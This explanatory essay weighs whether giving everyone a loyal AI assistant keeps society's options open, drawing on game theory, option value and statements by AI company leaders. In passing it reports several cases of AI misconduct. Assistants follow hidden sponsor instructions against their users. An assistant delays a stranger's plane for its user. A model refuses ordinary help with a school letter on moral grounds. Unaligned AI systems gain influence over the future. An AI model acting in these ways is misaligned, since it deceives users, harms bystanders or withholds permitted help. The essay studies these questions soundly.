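# Whether giving every user a loyal AI preserves collective options or erodes them

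## What a loyal AI is, and what it means for a society to have an option

A loyal AI, or loyal assistant, is an artificial intelligence system that does what its user intends and puts that user's goals ahead of those of its maker or other people. The debate mostly concerns AI assistants that use large language models to hold conversations, browse the web, write software, buy things and negotiate for their users. Several AI companies and writers want everyone to have a capable loyal assistant, reasoning that nobody could then dominate everybody else and the future would stay open. Critics reply that people who gain power individually may race each other, use up shared resources, or act alone in ways that nobody can reverse. Society as a whole would then lose choices it once had, even though each person could do more than before.

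The dispute is over which of two arrangements keeps more choices open. Under *wide distribution*, nearly everyone can direct a capable loyal AI. Under *central control*, one body or a few decide what the most capable AI does and who may use it. The answer depends a good deal on what it means for a choice to be open, and to whom. It also depends on what loyalty means, which is easier to settle.

### Loyalty to a user

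In an early definition, Aguirre, Dempsey and colleagues (*AI loyalty*, 2020) call an AI system loyal to the degree that its design minimises conflicts of interest, makes the remaining ones visible, and puts users' interests first. They model this on fiduciaries, professionals such as doctors and lawyers who have a duty to put their clients' interests above their own. They expect that a machine could be more loyal than a human professional, since it presumably has no salary or pride to protect.

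But a user's "interests" can mean what the user asks for or what would be good for the user, and these can differ. The essay *Instruction-following AGI is easier and more likely than value aligned AGI* favors following instructions (AGI, artificial general intelligence, is AI that can do roughly any mental work a person can). It compares the assistant to a good employee, who may be quite certain that the boss longs for a holiday but still doesn't clear the boss's calendar without asking. If told to set up a European division, the employee presents possible plans before making any commitments, because each plan would open and close different opportunities and the boss will want a say. The essay calls this "do what I mean and check". The assistant has to understand the purpose of an instruction as well as its literal wording, but it doesn't act on a theory of the user's deeper good.

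An AI with values of its own would behave differently in the same office. It might book the holiday if it valued the boss's health, or refuse to help with the European division at all if it valued the welfare of humanity. *Machines of Faithful Obedience*, a 2025 essay by the computer scientist Boaz Barak, describes the purest form of the alternative, an AI that follows both the words and the intent of its instructions and reports truthfully on what it does. It has no inherent love for humanity, and nothing built into it makes it unable to carry out a harmful order. Barak acknowledges that a perfectly obedient AI would never do what the whistleblower Edward Snowden and other disobedient employees did, although he thinks such people have been essential to protecting the public from their own governments.

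The more familiar contrast is with an AI that serves its *provider*, the company or body that trains, owns or runs it. *AI Agents and the Law* (2025) gives the example of a shopping agent whose platform has given it hidden instructions to favour certain sellers even when they charge more. The user gets the item within the limits he set and notices nothing wrong, but he misses the cheaper offer that an agent working for him alone would have found. In *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (2026), models told to persuade used superlatives and emotional language for sponsored products 96 percentage points more often than for the rest, and gave books without a sponsor flat descriptions and extra caveats. Without the instruction to persuade, descriptions of sponsored and unsponsored products were practically indistinguishable. The slant therefore came from the instructions, and a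 user who cannot see them has little way of knowing whose interests the agent serves.

*The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (2024) treats an assistant's alignment as a relation among four parties: the AI, the user, the developer and society. An assistant can wrongly favour the developer at the user's expense, or the user at society's expense. Loyalty to the user rules out the first failure but does not by itself prevent the second.

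Aguirre and colleagues discuss a case from the computer scientist Stuart Russell. A man has promised the same evening to his wife, for their twentieth anniversary, and to a secretary-general who is flying in. His assistant solves the problem by delaying the secretary-general's plane. Aguirre and colleagues answer that true loyalty reflects the user's own values, and most users do not want strangers stranded on their behalf, so a loyal assistant would consider other people because its user would. They also favour giving other people's interests some minimum weight and setting some hard ethical limits. But they concede that if a user does not care about other people, an assistant that mirrors his values offers them no protection. They call this an inevitable result of putting powerful AI at the service of people with a great deal of liberty. A loyal assistant would therefore give other people's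 interests roughly the weight its user gives them, subject to any limits the law or the provider adds.

An AI could also be loyal to a firm, a nation or humanity as a whole. Aguirre and colleagues allow for this but think the word "loyal" fits less well there, because somebody must first decide how to combine the members' preferences. Giving everyone a loyal AI avoids that step because each assistant answers to one person. Any combining of preferences happens afterwards, among the people and their assistants.

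The AI systems of 2026 are not reliably loyal. *Just Ask for a Table* (2026) cites an earlier test in which most of twenty-three leading models, after a gentle nudge from the operator, recommended a sponsored flight at about twice the price. Everything that follows assumes loyal AI, because the question is what a society gets if it has such AI.

### Three things that "distributed" can mean

Companies that promise to put AI in everyone's hands may mean different things. In *Democratising AI*, Seger, Ovadya and colleagues (2023) found four meanings in use: letting more people use AI, letting more people help develop it, sharing the profits, and giving the public a say in how society governs it. These goals can conflict, because a public with a say in governance might choose to restrict access to a dangerous system. People can also benefit from a tool without having access to it. Their example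 is drug-discovery software, which a chemist could also use to find new toxins. A few licensed researchers could run it, and the medicines could still go to anyone who needs them.

For personal assistants, slightly different distinctions are useful: who may *use* the AI, who *directs* it (whose wishes prevail when wishes conflict), and who *owns and runs* it. Every customer may use the shopping agent with hidden instructions, but the platform directs it when its interests conflict with the customer's.

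A user can also direct an assistant without owning it. Lange (2026), in *AI Alignment and Fiduciary Obligation*, points out that the developer is a third party to every conversation between a user and a commercial assistant. The developer chose each of the assistant's features and can revise its behaviour, persona, memory and thresholds for intervening, while the user cannot inspect the training data or check whose interests the system serves. A user who fully directs a hosted assistant today may therefore lose that control with next month's update. Kapoor, Kolt and Lazar (2025), in *Build Agent Advocates, Not Platform Agents*, want to prevent this with agents that run on the user's own hardware or in an encrypted private cloud. *The Next Paradigm Is User-Centric Agent, Not Platform-Centric Service* (2026) likewise calls for a personal agent that the user fully owns and controls.

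| Arrangement | Who may use it | Who directs it | Who owns and runs it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hosted assistant with hidden sponsor instructions | Any customer | The user, except where the provider's instructions conflict | The provider |
| Hosted loyal assistant | Nearly everyone | The user | The provider |
| Loyal assistant on the user's own machine | Anyone with the hardware | The user | The user |
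| Central control | Whomever the controller admits | The controller | The controller, or firms under its orders |

Wide distribution, as defined above, concerns who directs the assistants, so it covers both a world where people run their assistants at home and one where three companies host eight billion of them. The difference affects how secure the arrangement is, since whoever runs the machines can change what they do. It also affects whether the arrangement can be reversed, because a provider can withdraw a hosted service but can't recall copies of a model that people have downloaded. Meta at first gave the weights of its language model LLaMA (the numbers that training produces, and that a person needs in order to run the model) only to researchers it approved case by case. Within about a week, Seger and colleagues note, somebody had leaked them for anyone to download.

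### Cohen's locked room

An *individual option* is a result that one person can bring about by their own choices. A *collective option* is a result that a group can bring about if its members act together. A society's options are not just its members' options added up, so giving each person more options does not necessarily give the society more. The philosopher G. A. Cohen gave a small example of this in "The Structure of Proletarian Unfreedom" (1983).

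Cohen imagines ten people in a locked room with one key, which lies at a different distance from each of them. Anyone who makes the effort to pick it up can unlock the door and leave, but the door then shuts for good behind that person. Nobody tries. Each prisoner is therefore free to leave, since no one else is competing for the exit, even though the ten could not all do so. Cohen used the example to describe workers under capitalism. He thought many individual workers could escape wage labour by starting a small business, but only because most others were not trying to. If they all tried, not all of them could succeed. He called this condition collective unfreedom, and held that it is compatible with each worker being individually free to leave.

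Each of the ten people in the room has the option to leave, but only one of them can use it. The group therefore has ten ways to get one person out and no way to get two out. Many of the things people might ask of a capable assistant have this structure. An assistant that can get its user to the front of a queue gives that user a real option, but if everyone in the queue has the same assistant, there is still only one person at the front.

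Cohen's description can be disputed. Each prisoner can leave only as long as the other nine leave the key alone, so arguably none of them is free to leave even as an individual. On this stricter reading, no individual has an option that the group lacks. But the stricter reading makes each person's options depend on what everyone else is able to do, which is already most of what Cohen needed. It also suggests that we should define "can" more exactly.

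### What each group can guarantee

In social choice theory, the study of how individual choices produce a common result, an *effectivity function* lists the results that each possible group of people can guarantee. Keiding and Peleg (2002), in *Representation of effectivity functions in coalition proof Nash equilibrium*, credit the concept to Hervé Moulin and Peleg and describe it as a formal picture of the power structure in a society. One can also read it as a constitution in which each entry gives a group the right to insist that the outcome fall within certain bounds.

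Let *N* be everyone, *C* a group within *N*, and *X* a set of possible results. The statement *X* ∈ *E*(*C*) means that the members of *C* have a joint plan that brings about some result in *X* no matter what everyone outside *C* does. In Cohen's room, no single prisoner can guarantee his own exit, because another might reach the key first. All ten together can guarantee the exit of any one prisoner they choose, but not of two.

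Pauly (2001), in *A Logical Framework for Coalitional Effectivity in Dynamic Procedures*, sets out a consistency rule called regularity that such a function should normally obey. If a group can guarantee a result in *X*, then the people outside the group cannot guarantee a result outside *X*. Otherwise both could use their power at once, and the outcome would have to be both in *X* and outside it. A further property, superadditivity, says that if one group can guarantee a result in *X* and a separate group can guarantee a result in *Y*, then together they can guarantee a result in both.

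Suppose that Anna and Ben each own half of a meadow, and that the meadow's rare plants survive only if both keep their half unploughed. Each owner either keeps or ploughs, which gives four possible results:

- both keep, and the meadow survives;
- Anna keeps and Ben ploughs, and the meadow is gone;
- Anna ploughs and Ben keeps, and the meadow is gone;
- both plough, and the meadow is gone.

Anna can end the meadow alone by ploughing her half, because the meadow is gone in both of the results where she ploughs. Ben can do the same with his half. If Anna keeps her half, she guarantees only that the result will be one of the two in which she keeps it, and the meadow survives in just one of those. The consistency rule gives the same answer without listing the results. Since Ben can guarantee that the meadow ends, Anna cannot guarantee that it survives. By superadditivity, the two of them can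 guarantee its survival together, because Anna can ensure that she keeps her half, Ben can ensure that he keeps his, and the meadow survives in the only result that fits both.

So each owner individually has the option of ending the meadow, but only the two together have the option of keeping it. With a hundred owners the imbalance is greater, because any one of them can end the meadow and the other ninety-nine cannot be sure of saving it even if they all agree. A better plough would help each owner do more with his own land, but it would not change who can guarantee the meadow's survival.

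In the room, each person could have something that they could not all have together, whereas in the meadow, the group can have something that no member can secure alone. Arguments about the distribution of AI involve both patterns, and an argument that works for one may not work for the other.

Pauly also reports a theorem with some bearing on central control. Suppose that some member could guarantee alone each thing the whole group can guarantee, though perhaps a different member for each thing. Given superadditivity and the other basic conditions, there must then be a dictator, one particular member whose choices settle everything. This rules out a community of self-sufficient people who each control a separate domain. Wherever power is divided, groups can sometimes achieve more than any member can alone. Dividing power therefore gives a society options beyond those of its most powerful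 member, but it also makes those options depend on people managing to act together. A central controller that owned the whole meadow could keep it or plough it without asking anybody.

### Three senses in which an option is open

Pauly is explicit that an effectivity function covers what groups can achieve, independent of what they prefer, and that predicting behaviour requires adding their preferences. A collective option can therefore be open in at least three senses.

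An option may be *physically possible*, meaning that nothing in nature rules it out. It may be *achievable if all act together*, which also requires that the people concerned have the means between them. A mass exit is physically possible for Cohen's ten prisoners, since somebody outside could break down the door, but the ten cannot achieve it even together. And it may be an option that people will actually *reach by following their own incentives*, without anyone forcing them or a contract holding them to a joint plan.

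The last sense depends on the idea of an *equilibrium*, a set of choices from which no one gains by changing their own choice alone. Applied to the meadow, one of the examples in Keiding and Peleg gives each owner 1 if both keep and 0 otherwise. Both keeping is then an equilibrium, but both ploughing is one too, because if Ben ploughs, the meadow is gone whatever Anna does, and she gains nothing by holding back. The two owners want the same thing and can still end up without it if each expects the other to plough. In this version, a conversation would probably be enough to save the meadow.

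In another of their games, by contrast, two players have a pair of choices that would give each of them 2, but the first player can get 3 by switching alone, which leaves the second with nothing. The second player foresees this and makes a safer choice, and the only equilibrium gives each of them 1. Getting 2 each is still physically possible, and the players could do it by acting together, but their incentives have closed the option. An option is *closed* when people can no longer take it up, either because their incentives prevent it or because it has become physically impossible.

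Options often fail first because incentives stop supporting them, and only later become physically impossible. Suppose crop prices rise until each owner of the meadow would rather plough than keep it, whatever the neighbour does. Incentives will then no longer preserve the meadow, but the plants are still there, and a contract, a subsidy or a law could save them. Once someone ploughs and the seeds die, the option is physically closed and a contract is no longer any use. Options don't always fail in this order, since an earthquake could destroy the meadow while its owners still wanted to keep it. But when they do, the loss is reversible for a time after it begins, and anyone who checks only whether an outcome is physically possible won't notice the loss until that time has passed.

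*Lock-in* is the extreme case of this process, a state of affairs that later people cannot change even if they want to. Pauly's framework can express it because it gives each state of the world its own effectivity function, so an act today also determines which powers people will have tomorrow. Before the ploughing, Anna and Ben together can guarantee that the meadow survives. Afterwards no group can, not even everyone together. Pauly also distinguishes what a coalition can bring about at one moment from what it can maintain over time. For the meadow to survive, both owners must preserve their halves every year, because either one can destroy it in an afternoon.

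### What it is worth to keep an option

None of this shows that keeping an option is worth the trouble. In 1974, while studying land development, the economists Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher, and separately Claude Henry, worked out a way to put a number on the value of keeping an option. They called this quasi-option value. Most people now call it *option value*, although economists also use that term for a different idea related to risk aversion.

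Take a site on which someone could build. Building now yields 10. In a year's time it will become clear whether the untouched site is worth 30 or nothing, and at present the odds are even. Building in a year's time, once this is known, would still yield 9. There are three policies to compare:

- Build now: 10.
- Decide now never to build: ½ × 30 + ½ × 0 = 15.
- Wait, then keep the site if it proves valuable and build if it does not: ½ × 30 + ½ × 9 = 19.5.

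Waiting is the best choice here. The OECD's *Quasi-option value*, a chapter in its handbook on cost-benefit analysis, measures the option value as the gap between the value of waiting and that of the better immediate commitment, which is 19.5 − 15 = 4.5. This equals the 50% chance that the site turns out worthless, multiplied by the 9 that one can still get by building in that case.

The same calculation can reverse a decision. Suppose building now yields 17 and everything else stays the same. Someone who compares only "build now" with "never build" will build, because 17 is more than 15. But waiting is still worth 19.5, so building now is a mistake, and nobody can undo it. The calculation uses only averages and doesn't assume any aversion to risk or special value in untouched land.

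Fisher (1997), in *Investment Under Uncertainty and Option Value in Environmental Economics*, returns to the 1974 model and points out that its result holds only if the decision-maker learns something by waiting and is still free to act on it. If the decision-maker learned nothing during the year, waiting would be worth 15, the same as deciding never to build, and the option value would be zero. New information would also be useless if the choice were no longer available.

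The condition about freedom to act is hard for a whole society to meet. The model has one owner, who can choose to wait. If Anna and Ben each own half the site instead, and any building spoils the untouched part, they can get the 19.5 only if both wait. Waiting is then a collective option, open to the pair but to neither alone, and everything that was true of the meadow is true of it. A society may therefore know that waiting is worth more than acting now and still be unable to wait.

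Keeping an option open also means giving something up. In the example the loss is small. If the site proves worthless, the owner ends up with 9 instead of the 10 that building at once would have brought. The loss can be much larger. The OECD chapter discusses the argument that governments should put off action on global warming until the science improves. Delay avoids irreversible spending on measures that might prove unnecessary, but warming continues in the meantime and is also irreversible, so waiting keeps one option open while closing another. There is not much evidence on how large option values are in practice. According to the same chapter, a study of tropical forest in Costa Rica found that uncertainty justified saving more of the forest, but this effect was considerably smaller than the effect of correctly estimating more ordinary values, such as what the forest is worth to the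 rest of the world.

Some options should be closed. A country that abolishes slavery takes an option away from anyone who might later want to own slaves, and it intends the change to be permanent. The number of options a society has is therefore a poor measure of how well it is doing. What matters is which options it has and what it takes to keep them. Anna and Ben might sign a covenant that forbids them and all later owners of their land from ploughing it. Each would give up the individual option to plough, and in return they would have a meadow that neither could have secured alone.

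## The argument that wide distribution keeps options open

People who want everyone to have a loyal AI usually start from the fear that one company, government or machine will otherwise command far more intelligence than everybody else. That actor would then decide which futures remain available, and nobody could overrule it. Proponents want a *balance of power* instead, in which no actor is strong enough to override all the others.

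### Who makes the argument, and what they sell

When OpenAI (2015) announced itself as a non-profit laboratory, it wrote that AI should be "an extension of individual human wills" and that people should share it as broadly and evenly as they safely could. Conn's *OpenAI Announced* (2015) and MIT Technology Review's *A Billion-Dollar Effort to Make a Kinder AI* (2015) both quote the original sentence with the ending "as is possible safely", but the version now on OpenAI's website ends "as possible".

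Altman, now OpenAI's chief executive, restated the aim in *Our principles* (2026). He writes that either a handful of companies will use and control superintelligence (AI well beyond human ability) or people will hold that power in a decentralised way, and he thinks the second is much better. His version has more conditions than the others. He wants democratic processes, rather than the labs alone, to settle the key decisions about AI. He also expects periods when OpenAI must work with governments on serious safety problems before going further, and can imagine having to trade some of people's empowerment for more resilience.

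Meta's *Personal Superintelligence*, a July 2025 letter by its chief executive Mark Zuckerberg, promises everyone an AI that helps them pursue their own goals. He contrasts this with a plan he attributes to others in the industry, to direct superintelligence centrally towards automating all valuable work while humanity lives on a dole. The letter focuses on what people could do with a personal AI and hardly mentions safety through competition. Zuckerberg makes the safety argument in Meta's *The Future is for Everyone* (August 2026), where he calls balance of power the foundation of safety. He told Axios that centralisation worries him more than any of the specific risks other people discuss.

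Two writers who do not run AI companies make other versions of this argument. In "Balance of power" (December 2025), Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the blockchain network Ethereum, says he fears concentrated power in business, in government and in mobs. He observes that a proprietary product can reach everybody while only one firm can change it, so he wants policy to spread control of the technology as well as its use. Boaz Barak, whose account of a perfectly obedient AI came up earlier, argues in *All Watched Over* (2026) that no party should have a monopoly on intelligence, and he includes the AI itself among the parties. He is less confident than Zuckerberg. He worries that concentration is the default, because AI systems improve with more computing power, data and electricity and so are growing bigger and more expensive.

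Most of these people would gain if others agreed with them. OpenAI and Meta both want billions of users, and Altman cites the goal of universal prosperity to explain why his company buys huge amounts of computing power while its revenue is relatively small. According to Fortune (2026), Meta has struggled to keep up with OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. In his essay, Zuckerberg asks governments not to delay American releases even by a month and to loosen the restrictions on training data. Both changes would help a company trying to catch up. Much of Buterin's wealth is in Ethereum's currency, and Ethereum's appeal depends on people distrusting central operators. Barak works on AI safety at OpenAI and wrote his essay after a discussion with Altman, though he states that it doesn't represent the views of Altman or the company.

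An argument can be sound even if the person making it profits from it. The companies' interests do help to explain why their versions keep a role for the provider. Meta's customers would direct their agents, but Meta would own and run most of them, except those using models it releases for anyone to download.

Put together, the statements amount to an argument with four premises:

1. People's values differ, so no single controller can serve everyone.
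2. A sole controller can close options for everyone else, and nobody can check it.
3. A loyal AI makes each person strong enough to check others.
4. When people check one another, society's choices stay open.

### Different values and one controller

Zuckerberg thinks it is a mistake to look for a single benevolent superintelligence. People's values conflict, so any such system would have to put some people's values above others' and could not be benevolent to everyone. His example is a leading model that refused to help draft a letter to prospective parents at a school on the grounds that standardised testing is unethical. Barak has a related worry about a suggestion by Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, that AI systems might one day give resources to people according to what the systems think makes sense to reward. Amodei admits deep uncertainty about this, but Barak objects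 that it would make the AI a kind of parent, which is close to a benevolent dictator.

But a controller could enforce a short list of rules, against violence for example, and otherwise let people live as they choose, as liberal governments try to do. Giving everyone an assistant doesn't make the disagreements go away either. If Anna wants the meadow and Ben wants a wheat field, one of them will be disappointed whether a controller decides or their assistants compete over it. Wide distribution also needs a short list of rules, and somebody has to write them. Zuckerberg keeps some legal and safety boundaries on what agents may do, and Barak wants to train guardrails into the models.

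A defender of wide distribution can accept all this and ask who would choose the controller's list. Under central control, the party that writes the rules also enforces them, hears complaints about them and can add to them later, whereas wide distribution leaves people who lose one dispute with the means to pursue the next. This is a good reply, but it no longer depends on people having different values. A tolerant controller could serve people with very different values fairly well while it stayed tolerant. The difficulty is what anyone could do if it stopped.

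### Whether anyone could check a sole controller

In terms of effectivity functions, a perfect central controller can guarantee any possible result, so by Pauly's consistency rule everyone else together can rule out nothing. The controller may be kind, but nobody can correct it if it makes a mistake, and if a worse person inherits its position, nobody can remove them. Barak attributes the survival of the United States over 250 years to its checks and balances, since its presidents have not all been saints or geniuses. He also doubts that a society can pass through central control on the way to something freer, because bloody revolutions so often end in authoritarian regimes.

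When OpenAI was founded, the blogger Scott Alexander argued in *Should AI Be Open?* (2015) that this danger was overrated. He pointed out that a government can break up a monopoly, as the American government threatened to do with Microsoft, and that the United States, when it was the only country with nuclear weapons, destroyed two cities but then mostly failed to press its advantage. He worried more about distributing AI widely. In his parable, the elites of the 1920s are so afraid of an atomic despot that they send every household instructions for making a bomb from car parts, which blows up half the planet if anyone assembles it wrongly.

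Alexander's reassurance about governments holds only while the government is stronger than the monopolist, and it does not help if the government is the monopolist. He accepts the first limit. If AI could make its owner stronger than the American military before anyone had time to respond, he writes, a malicious owner would be a real worry, although he takes this as a reason not to give such a person the research. The American nuclear monopoly ended within a few years because other countries could build their own bombs, but whoever controlled by far the most capable AI might prevent others from building a rival.

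The meadow example suggests a different objection, which is that a sole controller can close any option but can also keep any option open, including the ones that divided owners tend to lose. The premise therefore shows that society's options would depend on the controller's will, but not that the controller would close them. Some people see that dependence as a loss in itself, because a population that needs the controller's permission for everything has no collective options of its own, however generous the controller is. That argument will be less persuasive to someone who cares mainly about whether the meadow's rare plants survive.

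### Whether an assistant makes each person strong enough

The claim that many AIs would hold each other in check dates from OpenAI's founding. In a 2015 interview that Alexander quotes, the journalist Steven Levy asked whether free access would empower "Dr. Evil". Altman answered that most people are good and together restrain the bad ones, and that many AIs would likewise stop the occasional bad actor. A single AI in the wrong hands would meet no such resistance.

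Zuckerberg also argues that personal agents will have to be loyal to be widely used. People won't trust agents that act against their interests, so if billions of people use and scrutinise them, somebody must have solved the problem of aligning them. The hidden sponsor instructions described earlier weaken this argument, because users can't scrutinise instructions they can't see. The technology newsletter Platformer objects more broadly that Zuckerberg's essay replaces the question of whether people can control AI systems with the question of who has them. Both objections to his plan are serious, but this report assumes that assistants are loyal, so the remaining question is whether loyal assistants would make people strong enough.

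Strength in a conflict is relative, so an assistant that doubles what everyone can do leaves each person as strong as before compared with their neighbours. The weak remain at a disadvantage to anyone who has two assistants. Petter Bae Brandtzaeg (2026), a professor of media innovation, argues in *No Zuckerberg, The Future is Not Just For Individuals* that equal access to an agent does not make power equal, because the companies that control the data centres still decide which models exist, how they behave and what they cost.

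Zuckerberg partly answers this. He wants several leading labs whose models have different values, some openly released models, independent directors at Meta who approve its safety criteria, and a private mode in which even Meta can't see what a user's agent knows. Only the openly released models keep a provider from changing or withdrawing an agent, which is the power that matters when a user and a provider are in conflict.

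The essay's positions on misuse and tyranny are also in tension. On misuse, Zuckerberg writes that society must always give defenders such as the police and the military more power and resources than the bad actors they restrain, including more computing power and sometimes more advanced models. On tyranny, he relies on individuals to check governments. No citizen with a personal agent could do that alone against a state that has many more copies of the same agent. In democracies, the police can already overpower any one person, but the public can vote out the government, go to court or refuse to cooperate. Most of these checks work because many people use them together. The premise is therefore more plausible if it means that loyal AI makes people *jointly* strong enough, and then it depends on their ability to act together.

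### The superintelligent lawyer

Zuckerberg illustrates the argument with three thought experiments. If only one person had a superintelligent lawyer, that person would have an unfair advantage in court even when wrong on the merits, but if everyone had one, justice would be fairer and more efficient than it is today. If only one person had superhuman hacking skill, that person could break into almost anything, but if everyone had it, they would use it to secure every system. If only one business had superintelligence, it would outcompete all the others, but if everyone had it, the economy would be more dynamic.

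In all three cases it is easy to agree that one owner would be a bad thing. It is less obvious that the opposite arrangement improves on the present. A simple model of a contest helps with the lawyers. Let a lawsuit be worth 100 to whoever wins it, and let the two sides spend *x* and *y* on it. If the odds follow spending, the first side wins with probability *x*/(*x* + *y*), so its expected gain is

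100*x*/(*x* + *y*) − *x*.

Another unit of spending is worthwhile for a side as long as it adds more than one unit to that side's expected winnings. If the side spends *x* and its rival spends *y*, another unit adds 100*y*/(*x* + *y*)². When both spend the same amount, this equals 100/(4*x*), which falls to 1 when *x* is 25. Each side therefore spends 25, and together they spend half the value of the prize on the fight.

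Suppose instead that the odds follow the square of spending, so a side that spends twice as much as the other is four times as likely to win. Another unit now adds 200/(4*x*), and each side keeps spending until it reaches 50. Their chances are still even, but together they spend the whole 100.

The third row below shows a lawsuit where only one side has the better lawyer, and each unit that side spends counts as much as four of the other side's.

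| The two sides | Chances of winning | Each side spends | Left of the 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal, odds follow spending | 50% and 50% | 25 | 50 |
| Equal, odds follow the square of spending | 50% and 50% | 50 | 0 |
| One has a lawyer four times as effective, odds follow spending | 80% and 20% | 16 | 68 |

Zuckerberg is right about fairness. When the weaker side gets the same lawyer, its chance of winning rises from 20% to 50%, and its expected gain, after costs, rises from 4 to 25. That would matter a great deal to people who can't afford a lawyer now. But total spending also rises, from 32 to 50, because an even contest gives both sides more reason to spend. If AI makes legal work ten times cheaper for everyone, each side still spends 25, because only the ratio of their efforts affects the odds, and the court receives ten times as many documents. If AI also makes small differences in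 preparation more decisive, the result moves towards the second row.

If both sides spent only 10, each would gain 40 on average instead of 25. But either side could then raise its gain to about 47 by spending 22, and a loyal lawyer would point this out. The parties' incentives therefore rule out a cheaper trial, a collective option that would leave both better off.

In the model so far, a trial is a fight with no right answer, and Zuckerberg could fairly object to that. Courts are supposed to find out who is in the right, and two excellent lawyers may bring out evidence that two mediocre ones would miss. The four-to-one advantage might belong to whichever side has the better case, because a true account is easier to support than a false one once both sides have investigated properly. The third row would then describe quite a good court, in which the right side wins 80% of the time and both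 sides spend less than they would if the truth made no difference. This objection depends on whether better lawyers would make the merits matter more or only make effort matter more. Zuckerberg assumes the former without giving evidence for it. It seems likelier in disputes about facts that documents can settle than in disputes about what a reasonable person would have done.

### Blocking and deciding together

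Giving everyone enough power to check everyone else can keep society's choices open, but it doesn't always. Suppose Anna and Ben each own half of a meadow, and each has an assistant that can stop the other's plough. Anna can then guarantee that the meadow survives by keeping her own half and protecting Ben's, and Ben can do the same. Neither can destroy it alone any more, though they can still agree to plough it. At its best, then, a balance of power protects an option that was fragile before.

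Now suppose that a drought is killing the plants and the only way to save them is to dig a ditch across both halves. The same power to block now lets either owner cause the loss of the meadow by refusing. With a hundred owners, each independently 99% likely to agree, the chance that they all agree is only about 37%. The power to block protects options that someone's action would destroy, but it endangers options that survive only if people act together. Climate change and pandemics, two of the problems that Brandtzaeg says no number of personal assistants will solve, are largely of this second kind. He criticises Zuckerberg for mistaking the lack of a single centre of control for democracy.

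*Mark Zuckerberg's AI Future*, from the analyst's blog Serious Insights, similarly notes that democratic checks and balances depend on constitutions, due process and enforceable rights, and do not arise merely because several powerful parties make competing claims. Competing interests may settle into a balance, but they may also produce collusion or an arms race. The American system that Barak admires is based on a written constitution, so it supports this objection at least as well as it supports his conclusion.

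The advocates recognise the problem. Altman asks for democratic decisions alongside access, and Zuckerberg cites Western democratic institutions as his model of a balance of power. They could also argue that spreading power is necessary for democracy even if it isn't enough, since a public with no power of its own cannot make a government respect its votes. This is probably the best defence of the fourth premise, but it changes what the premise claims. Legislatures and elections work partly because they limit each person's power to block. Fifty-one owners out of a hundred can order the ditch, and the other forty-nine have to accept it. Majority rule could become harder to enforce if everyone's assistant is good at resisting unwelcome decisions. Mutual checks preserve society's choices when people also have a way to make decisions that bind those who disagree, and handing out assistants doesn't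 by itself provide one.

### The strategy-stealing argument

A more formal argument for expecting widely spread power to last comes from AI safety theory. In 2019 the AI researcher Paul Christiano considered a world in which people control 99% of all resources and AI systems with goals that no human shares control the other 1%. He argued that people could expect to keep about 99% of the influence over the long-run future if any strategy open to those systems has a counterpart that a similarly sized group of people can use to gain a similar amount of influence. He called this condition the *strategy-stealing assumption*. The same reasoning applies if people who want to dominate the rest control the 1% and everyone has a loyal assistant.

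The mathematics comes from Jessica Taylor's *Strategies for coalitions in unit sum games*. In her games, players divide a fixed total of 1, and the rules are symmetric, so swapping two players' actions also swaps their shares. If one of a hundred players is hostile, the other ninety-nine can each use the hostile player's strategy. If that strategy is random, they use the same probabilities but choose their actions independently. By symmetry, all hundred players then have the same expected share, 1/100, so the ninety-nine together expect 99/100.

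The general proof works in the same way. Suppose the large group has at least (*k* − 1)/*k* of the players, for some whole number *k* above 1. It divides itself into *k* − 1 copies of the small group, and any players left over do as they like. The *k* equal groups can't have more than 1 between them, so the small group expects at most 1/*k* and the large group keeps at least (*k* − 1)/*k*. The copies don't need to coordinate with one another, which helps because large groups tend to coordinate poorly.

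Readers of Taylor's post soon found that the guarantee is weaker for smaller majorities. For example, in a game with five players, each chooses red or blue, and those who pick the more popular colour each pay 1 unit, to be divided among the others. If two players team up and one picks red while the other picks blue, the other three do best by splitting two and one, but they still lose half a unit between them. When the payoffs are rewritten as shares of a fixed total, the three make up 60% of the players and get 50% of the total.

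But Taylor also proves that a majority can expect to take almost everything in a game whose rules treat all players alike. Each player names a number from 1 to 100, and the total is divided among those who name the most popular number. A majority can secretly pick a number at random and all name it. Everyone else has a one in a hundred chance of guessing it, so together they expect at most 1% of the total. So equal assistants would not protect a minority from a majority that conspired against it.

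To copy a strategy without adopting its goal, people need to copy its pursuit of *flexible influence*, meaning resources and power whose use can be decided later. Money, land and computing power are mostly flexible. Christiano observed that a loyal AI can follow a hostile AI's investment strategy exactly, except that the profits go to its user. He stressed flexibility because people do not yet know what they want in the long run, and flexible influence keeps their options open. Some strategies do not build flexible influence. A faction that uses a parliament's obscure rules to favour one set of values, for example, gains an advantage that people with other values may be unable to copy.

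Christiano listed eleven ways in which the assumption could fail. He considered the most important to be that people might not manage to build AI that serves them, which a world of loyal assistants has solved by definition. Several of the others would remain:

- People need food, air and a working ecosystem. Someone who doesn't care about these things can threaten them, and people who depend on them can't credibly make the same threat.
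- Anyone who changes what a user wants also changes what the user's loyal assistant does, and some values may be easier to spread by persuasion than others.
- A group with 1% of the power might threaten to destroy everything unless it gets half. The other 99% have no use for such a threat.
- Reckless people can take profitable risks with the whole world that careful people won't copy.
- A minority with simple, explicit goals may combine into one efficient bloc, while the majority fails to form ninety-nine blocs that work equally well.
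- People spend most of what they have on their present lives. If the 1% invests everything in the future and the rest invest a tenth, it is 1 against 9.9, and the minority ends up with about 9% of the influence.

He did not think the assumption was strictly true, but considered it a good enough approximation to reason from. He also pointed out that a majority often doesn't need to copy anybody, because it can stop a minority from doing harm. But that depends on the majority being able to act together, and the proof was attractive mainly because it required so little of that ability.

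The more important limit for collective options is that the first line of the proof fixes the total at 1 before anyone moves. If the total is instead some amount *T* that depends on what everyone does, a hundred players who copy one another still expect *T*/100 each, however small *T* becomes. Christiano treated the total as nearly fixed because he was thinking of the very long run, in which what is achievable depends mostly on distant stars. Present decisions then mainly affect whose preferences carry weight, unless they cause extinction. Over a human lifetime the assumption is much less safe. In the lawsuit with two equal lawyers, neither side gains an advantage, but the fight can use up half or all of what they are fighting over. And if Ben ploughs and Anna copies him, the meadow is gone, even though each of them still owns half of the land, as the argument predicts.

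## How perfectly loyal assistants can produce results none of their users want

The two equally good lawyers in the lawsuit used up half the prize without either failing a client. A more loyal lawyer on either side would have changed nothing, because the loss came from how two loyal choices combined.

*Cooperation and Control in Delegation Games* (Sourbut, Hammond and Wood, 2024) offers a general model of such situations. In a *delegation game*, several users each hand their choices to their own AI agent. Only the agents act, and what each user gets depends on what all the agents do.

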